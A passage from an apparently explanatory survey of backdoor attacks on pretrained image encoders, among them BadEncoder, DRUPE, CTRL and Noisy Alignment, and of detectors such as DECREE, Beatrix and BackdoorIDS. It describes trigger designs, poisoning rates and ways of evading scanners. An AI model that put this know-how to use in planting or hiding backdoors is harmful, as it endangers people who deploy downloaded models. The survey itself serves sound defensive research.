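| Truck | either | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.80 | truck |
| Dog with square | clean | (0.88, 0.12) | −0.76 | dog |
| Dog with square | backdoored | (0.12, 0.88) | 0.76 | truck |

The classifier in the last row is working correctly when it outputs "truck", because it receives a truck's vector. Any other classifier that recognises trucks from these vectors would do the same, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the user will build one. When Jia and colleagues varied the classifier's size and training, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 94% and 100%.

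Without $L_1$, training could bring the patched dog and the reference truck together by moving both of them, say to (0.7, 0.5). $L_0$ would still be −1, but the classifier would compute 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 and output "dog". Jia and colleagues tested the need for each term by leaving out one at a time. With the clean encoder, accuracy was 76.1%, and the classifier labeled 10.4% of triggered pictures as trucks.

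| Training objective | Accuracy on clean pictures | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| Without $L_0$ | 76.5% | 9.5% |
| Without $L_1$ | 75.9% | 59.2% |
| Without $L_2$ | 50.1% | 9.1% |

Without the utility loss, the encoder's features for ordinary images drift, and the classifier built on them becomes less accurate. The classifier also no longer labels the reference truck as a truck, which weakens the attack because images with the trigger are given features similar to the truck's.

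The choice of reference image can also decide whether the attack works. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks. One gave an ASR of 99.7%, but the other two gave 11.6% and 0.2% because the user's classifier mislabelled them. Using all three together gave 99.2%. The main experiments all assume a reference image that the finished classifier labels correctly, which an attacker without access to that classifier could not confirm. Their success rates therefore apply to an attacker who has chosen a suitable image or used several.

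### Results on small encoders, Google's encoder and CLIP

Jia and colleagues planted backdoors in encoders they had trained on CIFAR10 and in copies of two public encoders, OpenAI's CLIP and one that Google had trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They then built classifiers for three tasks. GTSRB has 43 kinds of German traffic sign, SVHN has house numbers from street photographs, and STL10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles. The target classes included a priority sign, the digit one and a truck. The baseline is the share of triggered pictures that a classifier built on the clean encoder assigns to the target class.

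| Encoder | Task | Accuracy, clean → backdoored | Baseline | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 81.8% → 82.3% | 2.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 58.5% → 69.3% | 37.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 76.1% → 76.2% | 10.4% | 99.7% |
| Google | GTSRB | 76.5% → 78.4% | 5.5% | 98.9% |
| Google | SVHN | 72.6% → 73.8% | 32.3% | 99.9% |
| Google | STL10 | 95.7% → 95.7% | 10.2% | 100.0% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | GTSRB | 82.4% → 82.1% | 5.4% | 99.3% |
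| CLIP, trained classifier | SVHN | 70.6% → 70.3% | 20.8% | 100.0% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | STL10 | 97.1% → 96.7% | 10.0% | 99.8% |
| CLIP, class sentences only | GTSRB | 29.8% → 29.8% | 2.0% | 99.8% |
| CLIP, class sentences only | SVHN | 11.7% → 11.2% | 53.6% | 100.0% |
| CLIP, class sentences only | STL10 | 94.6% → 92.8% | 10.1% | 100.0% |

An encoder trained on STL10 pictures gave somewhat lower rates, from 95.0% to 98.5%. Jia and colleagues count every test picture, including those that already show the target, so a clean classifier scores about 10% on STL10. The baseline for SVHN with the CIFAR10 encoder is much higher, partly because the target, the digit one, is the most common digit.

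Jia and colleagues suspect that SVHN accuracy rose from 58.5% to 69.3% because the extra training gave the encoder better features for these cluttered pictures. The backdoor itself cannot be the reason. The clean encoder had no extra training, so the comparison mixes the effect of the backdoor with that of more training, as with BadDiffusion's FID scores.

Two of the CLIP results are not very informative because the classifiers are too inaccurate to deploy. Using only class sentences, CLIP correctly classifies 30% of traffic signs and 12% of house numbers. In the more informative STL10 result, the backdoor lowers accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, more than in any other row.

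An attacker who republishes someone else's encoder may not have its training images, but this matters only moderately. Using 10,000 photographs of food as shadow data for the CIFAR10 encoder lowered the ASR to 93.3% on GTSRB and 84.8% on SVHN, and left it at 98.2% on STL10. For CLIP, whose training data OpenAI has not released, Jia and colleagues used CIFAR10 images as shadow data throughout.

One encoder can also carry several backdoors. With squares of three colours in three positions, each tied to a different task, the ASR was 93.4% on GTSRB and 100% on the other two tasks. Jia and colleagues also adapted the Latent Backdoor Attack to this setting. This 2019 method plants the backdoor through a classifier built on the encoder and needs labelled pictures from the user's task. Its ASR never exceeded 25%, against about 99% for BadEncoder.

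### Why the defences of 2021 fell short

Jia and colleagues tested three defences designed for classifiers. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign every picture to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, that class is probably the backdoor's target. Neural Cleanse measures this difference with an anomaly index and reports a backdoor when the index exceeds 2. It detected no backdoor in the classifiers built on BadEncoder's encoders, where the index was 1.94 on GTSRB, 1.34 on SVHN and 1.25 on STL10.

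A later test had a different outcome for one of these tasks. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) backdoored an encoder with the SVHN digit one as the target. Neural Cleanse gave the SVHN classifier an index of 2.18, enough for an alarm, but gave classifiers built on the same encoder for STL10 and GTSRB only 1.23 and 1.49. ABS, another scanner, also detected the backdoor only in the SVHN classifier. With a single classifier per task, it's hard to say why the two teams' SVHN results differ. The missed backdoors on the other tasks are more important. A classifier for animals and vehicles has no class for the digit one, so a scanner that goes through its classes never reaches the target. To find the backdoor this way, a defender would have to build a classifier for the task the attacker had in mind.

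To use MNTD, a defender trains many clean and many backdoored models, records their outputs on selected inputs, and trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart. With 200 models of each kind, MNTD was 50% accurate on 20 classifiers, half of them built on a backdoored encoder, which is no better than guessing. Jia and colleagues, who ran the test, suspect this is because BadEncoder never interferes with the training of those classifiers. They then adapted MNTD to judge encoders directly. Its accuracy averaged 52%, but they tested only six encoders, which is too few to show much.

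Jia and colleagues acknowledge that more example models might have helped. MNTD's creators used up to 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models, but training time makes that difficult for encoders. Feng and colleagues cite 48 hours to train one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning. At that rate, a single machine would need more than 22 years to train 4,096 encoders.

PatchGuard limits how far any small patch can influence a classifier's output, rather than detecting backdoors. It also computes a certified accuracy, which is the share of test images for which no patch up to a given size could produce a wrong label. Against BadEncoder, the certified accuracy was 0 on all three tasks, so PatchGuard guaranteed nothing, but it still stopped roughly half of the attacks, lowering the ASR to 56% on GTSRB, 60% on SVHN and 46% on STL10. Jia and colleagues suspect that the bound is too pessimistic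 because it allows for a different patch on every image, while a backdoor uses the same one each time.

These failures made BadEncoder seem hard to detect in 2021. The later scanners that catch it examine the encoder's output vectors, which the attack manipulates.

### Two traces in feature space

*Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the vectors that a backdoored encoder produces for clean and triggered pictures. The vectors for clean pictures form a broad cloud, while those for triggered pictures form a small, dense clump some distance away.

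The Wasserstein metric measures the distance between two sets of points as roughly how far the points of one set would have to move to cover the other. Suppose one sample of clean pictures has points on a line at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and a second clean sample has points at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The points of the first would have to move by 0.1, 0 and 0.1 to cover the second. If triggered pictures all sit at 0.9, the moves are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. For the real encoder, the distance was 0.0075 between two random subsets of clean pictures and 0.1073 between clean and triggered pictures, about 14 times as much.

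The vectors of triggered pictures also contained a few numbers above 1.0, while almost all the numbers for clean pictures were smaller. BadEncoder's losses don't prevent this, because cosine similarity compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. A triggered picture with the vector (0.2, 1.8) satisfies $L_0$ just as well as one with the vector (0.1, 0.9).

The backdoor's other trace is how tightly the features of triggered pictures clump together. Tao and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.99 between pairs of triggered pictures, against 0.27 between pairs of clean ones. This follows almost directly from $L_0$, which, with a single reference image, can be low only if the features of every triggered picture point in nearly the same direction as that image's. If each has a similarity of 0.99 with the reference, each lies within about 8 degrees of it, so any two lie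 within about 16 degrees of each other and have a similarity of at least 0.96.

The trigger makes the features of different images nearly identical in a backdoored encoder, but not in a clean one. Feng and colleagues pasted the trigger onto 1,024 CIFAR10 images and measured an average feature similarity of 0.9904 in a backdoored encoder and 0.2922 in a clean one. Without the trigger, the averages were 0.2442 and 0.2193, so the two encoders are hard to tell apart by this measure unless the trigger is present.

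The traces partly overlap. A tight cluster can't cover a broad distribution even if it lies in the middle of it, so some of the Wasserstein distance comes from density alone. The traces also vary between encoders. In the table below, Tao and colleagues' relative distance is a closely related distance divided by the spread of the clean pictures.

| Encoder with BadEncoder's backdoor | Similarity, clean pictures | Similarity, triggered pictures | Relative distance |
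|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 0.99 | 10.6 to 13.6 |
| STL10 | 0.35 to 0.42 | 0.99 | 11.1 to 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.34 to 0.35 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 9.5 to 12.5 |
| CLIP | 0.72 | 0.89 | 12.6 |

The distance is large everywhere, but the difference in density shrinks on CLIP, where clean images already have similar features. Results from small research encoders may therefore overstate how reliably density reveals a backdoor in the models people download.

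### Beatrix looks for outlying vectors

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, built a detector for triggered inputs to ordinary classifiers and then tried it on BadEncoder. Beatrix multiplies the numbers in a picture's vector $v$ with one another, which gives the Gram matrix

$$G = v v^{\top}, \qquad G_{ij} = v_i v_j$$

For the truck at (0.1, 0.9), the distinct entries in the matrix are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.81. For a triggered picture at (0.2, 1.8), they are 0.04, 0.36 and 3.24. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 1, but every entry in the second matrix is four times as large. In a network's inner layers, each feature has a value at many positions in the picture, so Beatrix adds up the products over those positions. It also repeats the calculation with higher powers of the features to emphasise the strongest ones.

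The defender needs a small set of clean pictures to establish what is normal. For each entry, Beatrix computes the median over these pictures and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from the median. A few odd values distort these measures less than they distort an average and a standard deviation. Anything within ten MADs of the median counts as normal. If the third entry has a median of 0.80 and a MAD of 0.03 among clean trucks, the normal range runs from 0.50 to 1.10. The triggered picture's 3.24 scores (3.24 − 1.10)/1.10, or about 1.9, while an ordinary truck scores 0. A picture's deviation is its average score over all entries. The defender also computes the deviations of clean pictures and sets the alarm threshold above, for example, 99% of them.

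At a 1% false alarm rate, Beatrix caught 99.8% of triggered inputs to the backdoored copy of Google's encoder and 100% of those to the copy of CLIP. Ma and colleagues tested the infected models published with BadEncoder, so they did not choose the attack to suit their detector. Tao and colleagues got a similar result on smaller encoders. On a CIFAR10 encoder, Beatrix caught 987 of 1,000 triggered pictures and raised 48 false alarms on 1,000 clean ones.

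Even a low false alarm rate can be a burden. If one picture in 10,000 carries the trigger, a rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for each picture that does. Beatrix also checks pictures only as they arrive, so it cannot be used to determine whether an encoder is safe before someone uses the trigger.

### DECREE searches for a small trigger

A user can check an encoder before deploying it with DECREE, a scanner that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2023. Like Neural Cleanse, it searches for a trigger, but it needs no classes. It looks for a patch that makes the encoder produce similar vectors for different pictures, wherever in the feature space those vectors are.

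A candidate trigger consists of a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 give the share of each pixel that the pattern replaces. A picture $x$ with the candidate pasted on is $\tilde{x} = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot t$. The search then solves

$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \lVert m \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \cos\big(f'(\tilde{x}_p),\, f'(\tilde{x}_q)\big) > 0.99$$

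where $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered, and $N$ is the number of pictures in a batch. (Feng and colleagues print the mask the other way round, with 1 for an untouched pixel. Minimising its sum would then favour the largest trigger, so this is evidently a slip.)

A solution always exists, since a pattern that covers the whole picture makes all pictures identical, but the smallest one that works is much smaller on a backdoored encoder. A clean encoder gives a dog, a ship and a frog very different vectors, so the pattern has to cover a good part of each picture to make them agree, whereas a small patch is enough on a backdoored encoder. In an example from Tao and colleagues, the recovered trigger had a size of 13.55 on an encoder with BadEncoder's backdoor and 168.82 on a clean one, or about 1.3% and 16.5% of the pixels in a 32 × 32 picture.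 By default, DECREE treats anything below 10% as a sign of a backdoor.

Feng and colleagues ran DECREE on 444 encoders, using the same threshold for all of them. It caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. The encoders included versions of CLIP, encoders trained on ImageNet, and small encoders. The three it missed were all versions of CLIP whose target was a set of sentences instead of an image. The scan took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders. It also worked with pictures from outside the encoder's training data, which matters because publishers often don't release that data.

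For attacks with an image as the target, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99%. This favoured the scanner, DECREE, because these encoders are likely to cluster the features of triggered images most tightly. Feng and colleagues report that DECREE may fail on triggers that spread over the whole image and on some stealthier attacks, including one that only poisons the training data.

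Feng and colleagues also trained a BadEncoder-style attack to evade their scanner, DECREE. The recovered trigger grew to 14% of the image, which was above the threshold and so passed the scan, but the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They concluded that an attacker would struggle to get both a high success rate and a clean scan. If so, DECREE would be useful even against attackers who know how it works.

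### Backdoors without these traces

About a year later, Tao and colleagues overturned that conclusion by showing that a backdoor can work without either trace. Their attack, DRUPE, succeeded about 98% of the time on average, and Beatrix and DECREE did no better than chance at detecting it.

The traces therefore come from BadEncoder's particular objective, and an encoder can have a backdoor without them. BadDiffusion, by contrast, stops working without the shift in the noise that the Elijah scanner measures. A user whose encoder passes both Beatrix and DECREE can reasonably rule out BadEncoder in its original form with a patch trigger, but can't conclude that the encoder is clean. The near-perfect detection rates of 2022 and 2023 are for attacks that weren't designed to evade the scanners.

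Retraining gives some protection even when scanning fails. DRUPE's ASR on STL10 fell from 96.7% to 48.6% when Tao and colleagues trained the whole network on the user's task, instead of only the small classifier on top. But that takes far more computing power, and avoiding such training is a large part of why people download encoders. It also can't help someone who uses CLIP with class sentences and trains nothing.

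A newer detector, *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), divides a picture into 256 small tiles and covers them one by one in random order, recording the encoder's output vector after each. The vector of a clean picture drifts gradually as its content disappears, but the vector of a triggered picture hardly moves at first, because the trigger largely determines it. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the vector jumps to a value that reflects the remaining content. A clustering algorithm then groups the recorded vectors, and the detector flags the picture if there is more than one group.

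This sign is closer to what makes something a backdoor, because the trigger has to override the rest of the picture, whatever region of the feature space it leads to. BackdoorIDS caught 95.8% of triggered inputs for BadEncoder and 82.8% for DRUPE, and about half of the DRUPE inputs it missed did not activate the backdoor. It also wrongly flagged 17% of clean pictures for BadEncoder and 19% for DRUPE. In the BadEncoder test, fewer than a quarter of the flagged pictures carried the trigger, even though one in twenty of all the pictures did, a far higher share than most users would meet. If the system rejects every flagged picture, its accuracy on clean pictures falls from 79% to 66%.

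DECREE also did badly in a recent test on BadEncoder itself. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 224 × 224 pixel pictures, using a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. DECREE scored 0.48 on BadEncoder and 0.47 on DRUPE, while their own detector scored 0.89 and 0.81. Their detector uses a diffusion model to rebuild a picture from the suspect encoder's output and a separate encoder to compare its content with the original's. DECREE's low scores do not overturn its earlier results, because the test was for finding pictures that carried a trigger, and Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to judge whole encoders.

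## Planting a backdoor through unlabelled training images

In BadEncoder, the attacker trains the encoder. An attacker without that access can only supply pictures and hope that somebody trains on them. In a labelled dataset, the classic method is to add a trigger to pictures of many kinds and label them all as the target class, such as "truck". Self-supervised training ignores labels, so the attacker has to pair the trigger with the content of the pictures rather than with a label.

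The victim's contrastive loss then ties the trigger to a region of the representation space. Because this loss compares only vectors, the attack counts as representation-level when classified by training objective, even if the attacker never computes a representation.

### A patch on one category of pictures

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a small coloured square onto pictures from one category and left the rest of the data unchanged. They assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model or its training and posts the altered pictures online, where a program that collects training images may find them.

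The main experiments used ImageNet-100, about 130,000 photographs in 100 categories. Saha and colleagues put the square, 50 pixels wide, at a random place on half the photographs of one category, the target. These were about 650 photographs, or 0.5% of the data. They then trained encoders, built a classifier on each encoder from a small set of clean labelled pictures, and added the square to the test pictures. The table shows how many of the 4,950 test pictures from other categories the classifier assigned to the target, averaged over ten pairs of target and trigger.

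| Training method | Clean encoder | Poisoned encoder | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 17% |
| MAE | 13 | 82 | 2% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1% |

MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF all train the encoder to give two altered views of a picture similar vectors. The attack had little effect on the other three methods, which train the encoder to fill in hidden parts of a picture (MAE), recognise how far a picture has been rotated, or put its shuffled pieces in order. The different training tasks may explain this, but MAE's result could also be because Saha and colleagues retrained the whole network on labelled pictures instead of only adding a classifier.

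With BYOL, the ASR varied widely by target category, from 6% for vacuum cleaners to 74% for gas masks. With MoCo v2, poisoning every picture of the target category, 1% of the data, raised the average ASR to 34%, while poisoning 0.05% of the data had almost no effect. Poisoning 0.5% did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures.

Saha and colleagues suggest that the attack works because the square is rigid. A dog looks different in two crops of the same photograph, but the square looks nearly the same, so the encoder can easily match the views by detecting it. Since the square appears only on pictures of one category, the encoder comes to treat it as a feature of that category. In a control test, they showed the square in only one of the two views, and the MoCo v2 count fell from 461 to 52, which supports the idea that the square has to appear in both.

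### Triggers that survive augmentation

Random cropping can cut off the square or miss it, and the poisoned image then doesn't help the attack. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, tested this by fixing a patch in the lower right corner, where crops often miss it. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the ASR fell from 33% for a randomly placed patch to 10.5%, about the level of chance.

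Their own attack, CTRL, uses a spectral trigger, which slightly changes certain frequencies in the picture's colours. This produces a faint pattern that repeats across the whole picture, so every crop contains some of it. The attacker again adds the trigger only to pictures of the target category.

To explain the effect, Li and colleagues assume that the encoder's vector for a triggered picture $x_*$ is a weighted average of the vector for the clean picture $x$ and a vector for the trigger $r$:

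$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\, f(x) + \alpha\, f(r)$$

Training increases the similarity between the vectors of two views of the triggered picture. Write $c$ and $c'$ for the clean picture's vectors in the two views, and $t$ and $t'$ for the trigger's. Multiplied out, the similarity is

$$(1-\alpha)^2\, c \cdot c' + \alpha^2\, t \cdot t' + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,[\,c \cdot t' + t \cdot c'\,]$$

The bracket measures how closely the trigger's vector resembles the target picture's. Suppose $\alpha = 0.3$, the picture is a truck, and both truck and trigger look the same in the two views. The terms before the bracket are then 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The bracket adds nothing if the trigger's vector is at right angles to the truck's, and 0.42 if the two point the same way, which brings the total to 1. Training can therefore increase the similarity by moving the trigger's vector towards those of trucks, as long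 as the trigger survives in both views.

This derivation is imprecise because it treats the dot product of two vectors as their cosine similarity, even though cosine similarity ignores length. Two identical mixtures of the truck and trigger vectors have a cosine similarity of 1 even when those vectors are at right angles. But random cropping makes the mixtures differ. If one view contains more of the truck and the other more of the trigger, the mixtures' cosine similarity can reach 1 only when the truck and trigger vectors point in the same direction.

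Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of each dataset and trained encoders with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. The table shows the range of attack success rates across the three methods.

| Dataset | Randomly placed patch | CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33% to 53% | 62% to 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4% to 6% | 42% to 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 6% to 10% | 20% to 39% |

Their headline figure of at least 99% on CIFAR-10 depends on making the trigger stronger at test time than in training. The attacker can keep the trigger faint in the training images, where people might notice it, and strengthen it for the test. The results in the table use a test trigger twice as strong as the training one. In a separate experiment with SimCLR, the ASR rose from 36% when the two triggers were equally strong to 99% when the test trigger was five times as strong.

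If the attacker strengthens the trigger in the training pictures as well, the attack eventually stops working. For a triggered picture $\tilde{x}_*$ from another category and a clean picture $x$ of the target, Li and colleagues derive the lower bound

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde{x}_*)^\top f(x)\big] \ge \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.40 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.53 at 0.7 and −0.05 at 0.95. A falling lower bound doesn't prove that the similarity itself falls, but their measurements show that it does. As the trigger grew stronger, the share of a triggered picture's nearest neighbours that came from the target category rose from 0 to 100% and then dropped back to 0. The ASR followed a similar curve.

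A trigger can also fail because it is too much like an augmentation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, prove that if the trigger is one of the augmentations used in training, such as a colour shift, an attacker cannot plant it in a perfectly trained encoder, because such an encoder gives a picture the same vector with and without the augmentation.

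### Why label-based poisons stay near their true class

Self-supervised training can also defend against backdoors, which seems to conflict with these attacks. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) poisoned CIFAR-10 with a BadNets-style attack, adding a 2 × 2 pixel square to randomly chosen pictures and giving them all the target's label. In a network trained on the labels, the poisoned pictures formed their own cluster. When Huang and colleagues discarded the labels and trained with SimCLR, each poisoned picture lay near clean pictures of its true class.

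Their defence trains the encoder without labels, freezes it, and trains a classifier on the untrusted labels. It then keeps the half of the labels that fit best, discards the rest, and retrains the whole network on all the images. With 5% of the data poisoned, this cut the ASR from 100% to 1.0% but also lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 92.4%. Most of the protection comes from the encoder. A classifier trained on top of the frozen encoder with all the labels, including the false ones, had an ASR of only 5.2%. When the encoder was instead trained on the labels and the other steps were kept, the ASR stayed at 100%.

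The two sets of results are consistent because the attackers poisoned different pictures. BadNets poisons share a trigger and a false label but show different things. Without the label, nothing in the contrastive loss links a patched frog to trucks, and both of its views still show a frog. CTRL and the attack by Saha and colleagues put the trigger only on pictures of the target category, so the trigger and the category still appear together when the labels are discarded. These poisoned pictures also stay near their true class, which is the target.

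Huang and colleagues also tested an attack that poisons only pictures of the target class. It resembles Saha's, but its ASR with the frozen encoder was only 5.9%, probably because the trigger was the same 2 × 2 square. They argue that strong augmentation damages such patterns so much that the encoder cannot learn them. To work without labels, then, a trigger has to appear mainly with the target category and survive augmentation.

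They excluded Saha's attack from their study because they believed it requires control of the training. This is wrong, since Saha's attacker only supplies images. Their results therefore show that self-supervised training stops poisons designed for training with labels, but not whether it stops an attacker who expects self-supervised training.

### The same poisons with and without labels

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023), by the team behind CTRL, compares backdoor attacks on supervised and contrastive learning. Its framework, TRL, describes both kinds of attack by which images the attacker alters and which trigger they add. In supervised learning, the attacker can alter images of any class and relabel them, or alter only the target class and leave the labels correct. Contrastive attacks usually alter only the target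 class. The trigger can be a fixed patch, a spectral change like CTRL's, or a pattern that a generative model adapts to each image.

For patches and spectral triggers, Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data in both settings and altered only target-class images, so any difference should come from the training. They measured how fast the network learned the poisoned images and where their representations lay.

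A network trained on labels learns poisoned images early. With some triggers, the average loss on these images dropped to zero within a few epochs, long before the loss on clean ones, because a fixed pattern is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a class. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at nearly the same pace on all three datasets. Li and colleagues attribute this to the encoder having to learn about the pictured object, such as a truck, as well as the trigger from each poisoned image.

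To measure how far poisoned and clean pictures mix, they took clean pictures of the target class and found the $k$ nearest neighbours of each in the representation space. The candidates included equal numbers of pictures from every class, with the poisoned pictures counted as a class of their own. The entanglement ratio for a class $c$ is the average share of neighbours that belong to it:

$$\mathrm{ER}(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } x \text{ in class } c}{k}\right]$$

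If four of a clean truck's ten neighbours are clean trucks and three are poisoned pictures, it contributes 0.4 to the ratio for trucks and 0.3 to the ratio for poisons. In networks trained on labels, the ratio for poisons was about as low as for any unrelated class. It was much higher in contrastive encoders. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, for example, it was around 0.31, comparable to the ratio for the target class.

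If the poisoned pictures in this test came from the target class, as those in the training data did, some mixing would occur even without a backdoor, because a truck with a faint pattern on it is still a truck. The neighbour test in the CTRL paper avoids this problem by adding the trigger to pictures of every class, and it also showed strong mixing.

When the training images are unlabelled, the attack fails if the patch is too large. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the ASR was 10% for a patch one pixel wide, 57% for five pixels and 0.1% for ten. With BYOL and MoCo, it peaked at about 65% for ten pixels and fell below 1% for twenty. A patch twenty pixels wide covers 39% of a CIFAR-10 picture, which leaves little of the target object for the model to associate with the patch. In label-based attacks, the ASR rose quickly to around 100% as the patch grew and stayed there, since the false association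 comes from the label.

### Which defences fail

Many defences designed for labelled data search for poisoned pictures that a network learns unusually fast or stores separately. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the training pictures whose loss drops first. SCAn looks for classes whose features seem to mix two groups. Neural Cleanse, which had already missed most BadEncoder backdoors, searches the finished classifier for a small trigger. Li and colleagues ran all three on CIFAR-10. In the table, Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates 1% of the pictures and SCAn has a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

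| Defence | Trigger | Measure | Trained on labels | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Spectral | Poisons found | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| SCAn | Spectral | Poisons found | 63.0% | 28.0% |
| SCAn | Patch | Poisons found | 51.5% | 28.4% |
| Neural Cleanse | Spectral | Anomaly index | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| Neural Cleanse | Patch | Anomaly index | 4.57 | 1.09 |

The result for Anti-Backdoor Learning is the clearest, since picking 1% of the pictures at random would find 1% of the poisons. The other two results depend partly on the trigger. Neural Cleanse raises an alarm only when its score is above 2, so it missed the spectral trigger even in the network trained on labels. When Li and colleagues set SCAn's false alarm rate at 2%, it found 76.7% of the patch poisons in contrastive training, not far below the 85.5% it found with labels.

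Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, also worked better on the supervised network than on contrastive encoders. Removing about 240 neurons from the supervised network reduced the ASR to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive encoders, the ASR and accuracy fell together, and eliminating the backdoor required removing almost every neuron. STRIP, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when other images are laid over the input, caught 1.1% of triggered images at a false alarm rate of 1%, no better than chance.

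The decoupling defence also failed when the attacker had planned for unlabelled training. Its filter relies on poisoned pictures fitting their labels badly, but these poisoned pictures had correct labels, so the classifier was about as confident about them as about clean pictures of the target class.

Two other methods did better. The poisoned pictures lie among the target class, so a search for a separate cluster misses them. But they are packed much more tightly than any clean class, as BadEncoder's triggered pictures are, so a defence can find them by density. Li and colleagues clustered the training pictures by their vectors, deleted the densest groups and trained again. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, this removed 96.6% of the poisons and 10.2% of the clean pictures, and left ASR at 13.3% and accuracy at 80.1%.

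The filter has to remove almost all the poisons. With a stricter definition of a cluster and a 5% poisoning rate, it removed 97.8% of them, but the 55 or so that remained among some 47,000 images still gave an ASR of 59.8%. A slower clustering algorithm found 99.6% of the poisons at a 1% poisoning rate with no false alarms, but it took an hour and a half instead of ten seconds.

The other method prunes the finished encoder using only its weights. It removes channels that could greatly amplify small changes in the input, on the theory that triggers depend on them. With a well-chosen threshold, it reduced the ASR to 14.3% and kept accuracy at 80.4%, but the range of workable thresholds was much narrower than for a network trained on labels. When incomplete filtering had left the ASR at 43.8%, pruning then lowered it to 12.6%.

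### Noisy Alignment

Poisoning still gave much lower success rates than BadEncoder on larger pictures. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, trace the gap to something that BadEncoder's loss does and earlier poisons do not. They split a triggered picture's vector $v$ into a part along the reference image's direction $u$ and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. With $a = v^\top u$, the cosine similarity that BadEncoder maximises is

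$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

Training can increase the similarity by making $a$ larger or the remainder smaller. If $a = 0.6$ and the remainder has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Shrinking the remainder to 0.2 raises the similarity to 0.95 with no change in $a$. The remainder represents whatever else the picture shows, such as a panda. Earlier poisons put the trigger only on target pictures, so the encoder never learns to ignore a panda when the trigger is present. At test time, the panda can therefore outweigh the trigger.

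Noisy Alignment poisons the data with composites that join a picture of the target to an unrelated picture carrying the patch. Random cropping sometimes takes one view from each half. The contrastive loss then treats the patched crop and the target crop as two views of one picture and makes their vectors similar.

A composite differs from Saha's control test, where a trigger in only one view hardly worked. In that test, both views still showed the target object, so the encoder could match them by the object without using the square. In a composite, the view with the trigger doesn't show the target. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that content common to both views could give the encoder a shortcut.

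With 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment had an ASR of 84.8% with MoCo v2, 97.1% with SimSiam, 71.4% with BYOL and 64.8% with SimCLR. BadEncoder reached between 94% and 98%. BLTO, an earlier poisoning attack, did better than Noisy Alignment with BYOL, at 77.6%, but part of its success comes from a trigger that resembles the target. On CIFAR-10, BLTO's trigger produced the target label 80% to 90% of the time even in encoders with no backdoor.

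Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, later tested these attacks independently. Success rates on ImageNet-100 vary greatly from one team to another:

| Tests by | Saha's patch | CTRL | Noisy Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 9% to 29% | – | – |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | 6% to 10% | 20% to 39% | – |
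| Li and colleagues, 2023 | – | 42% to 48% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 34% to 70% | 0.1% to 5% | 65% to 97% |
| Dai and colleagues | near chance | near chance | about 85% to almost 100% |

The teams used different picture sizes, training lengths and shares of poisoned images, any of which could have affected their results. One known cause of the differences in CTRL's results is that its developers trained without Gaussian blur, a common augmentation that weakens fine patterns. When Chen and colleagues left blur out on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, CTRL's ASR rose from 22% to 81%. A poisoner who doesn't know the victim's augmentations therefore can't count on CTRL's published rates. On these larger pictures, only Noisy Alignment succeeded more than half the time in every test listed, though only two teams tested it.

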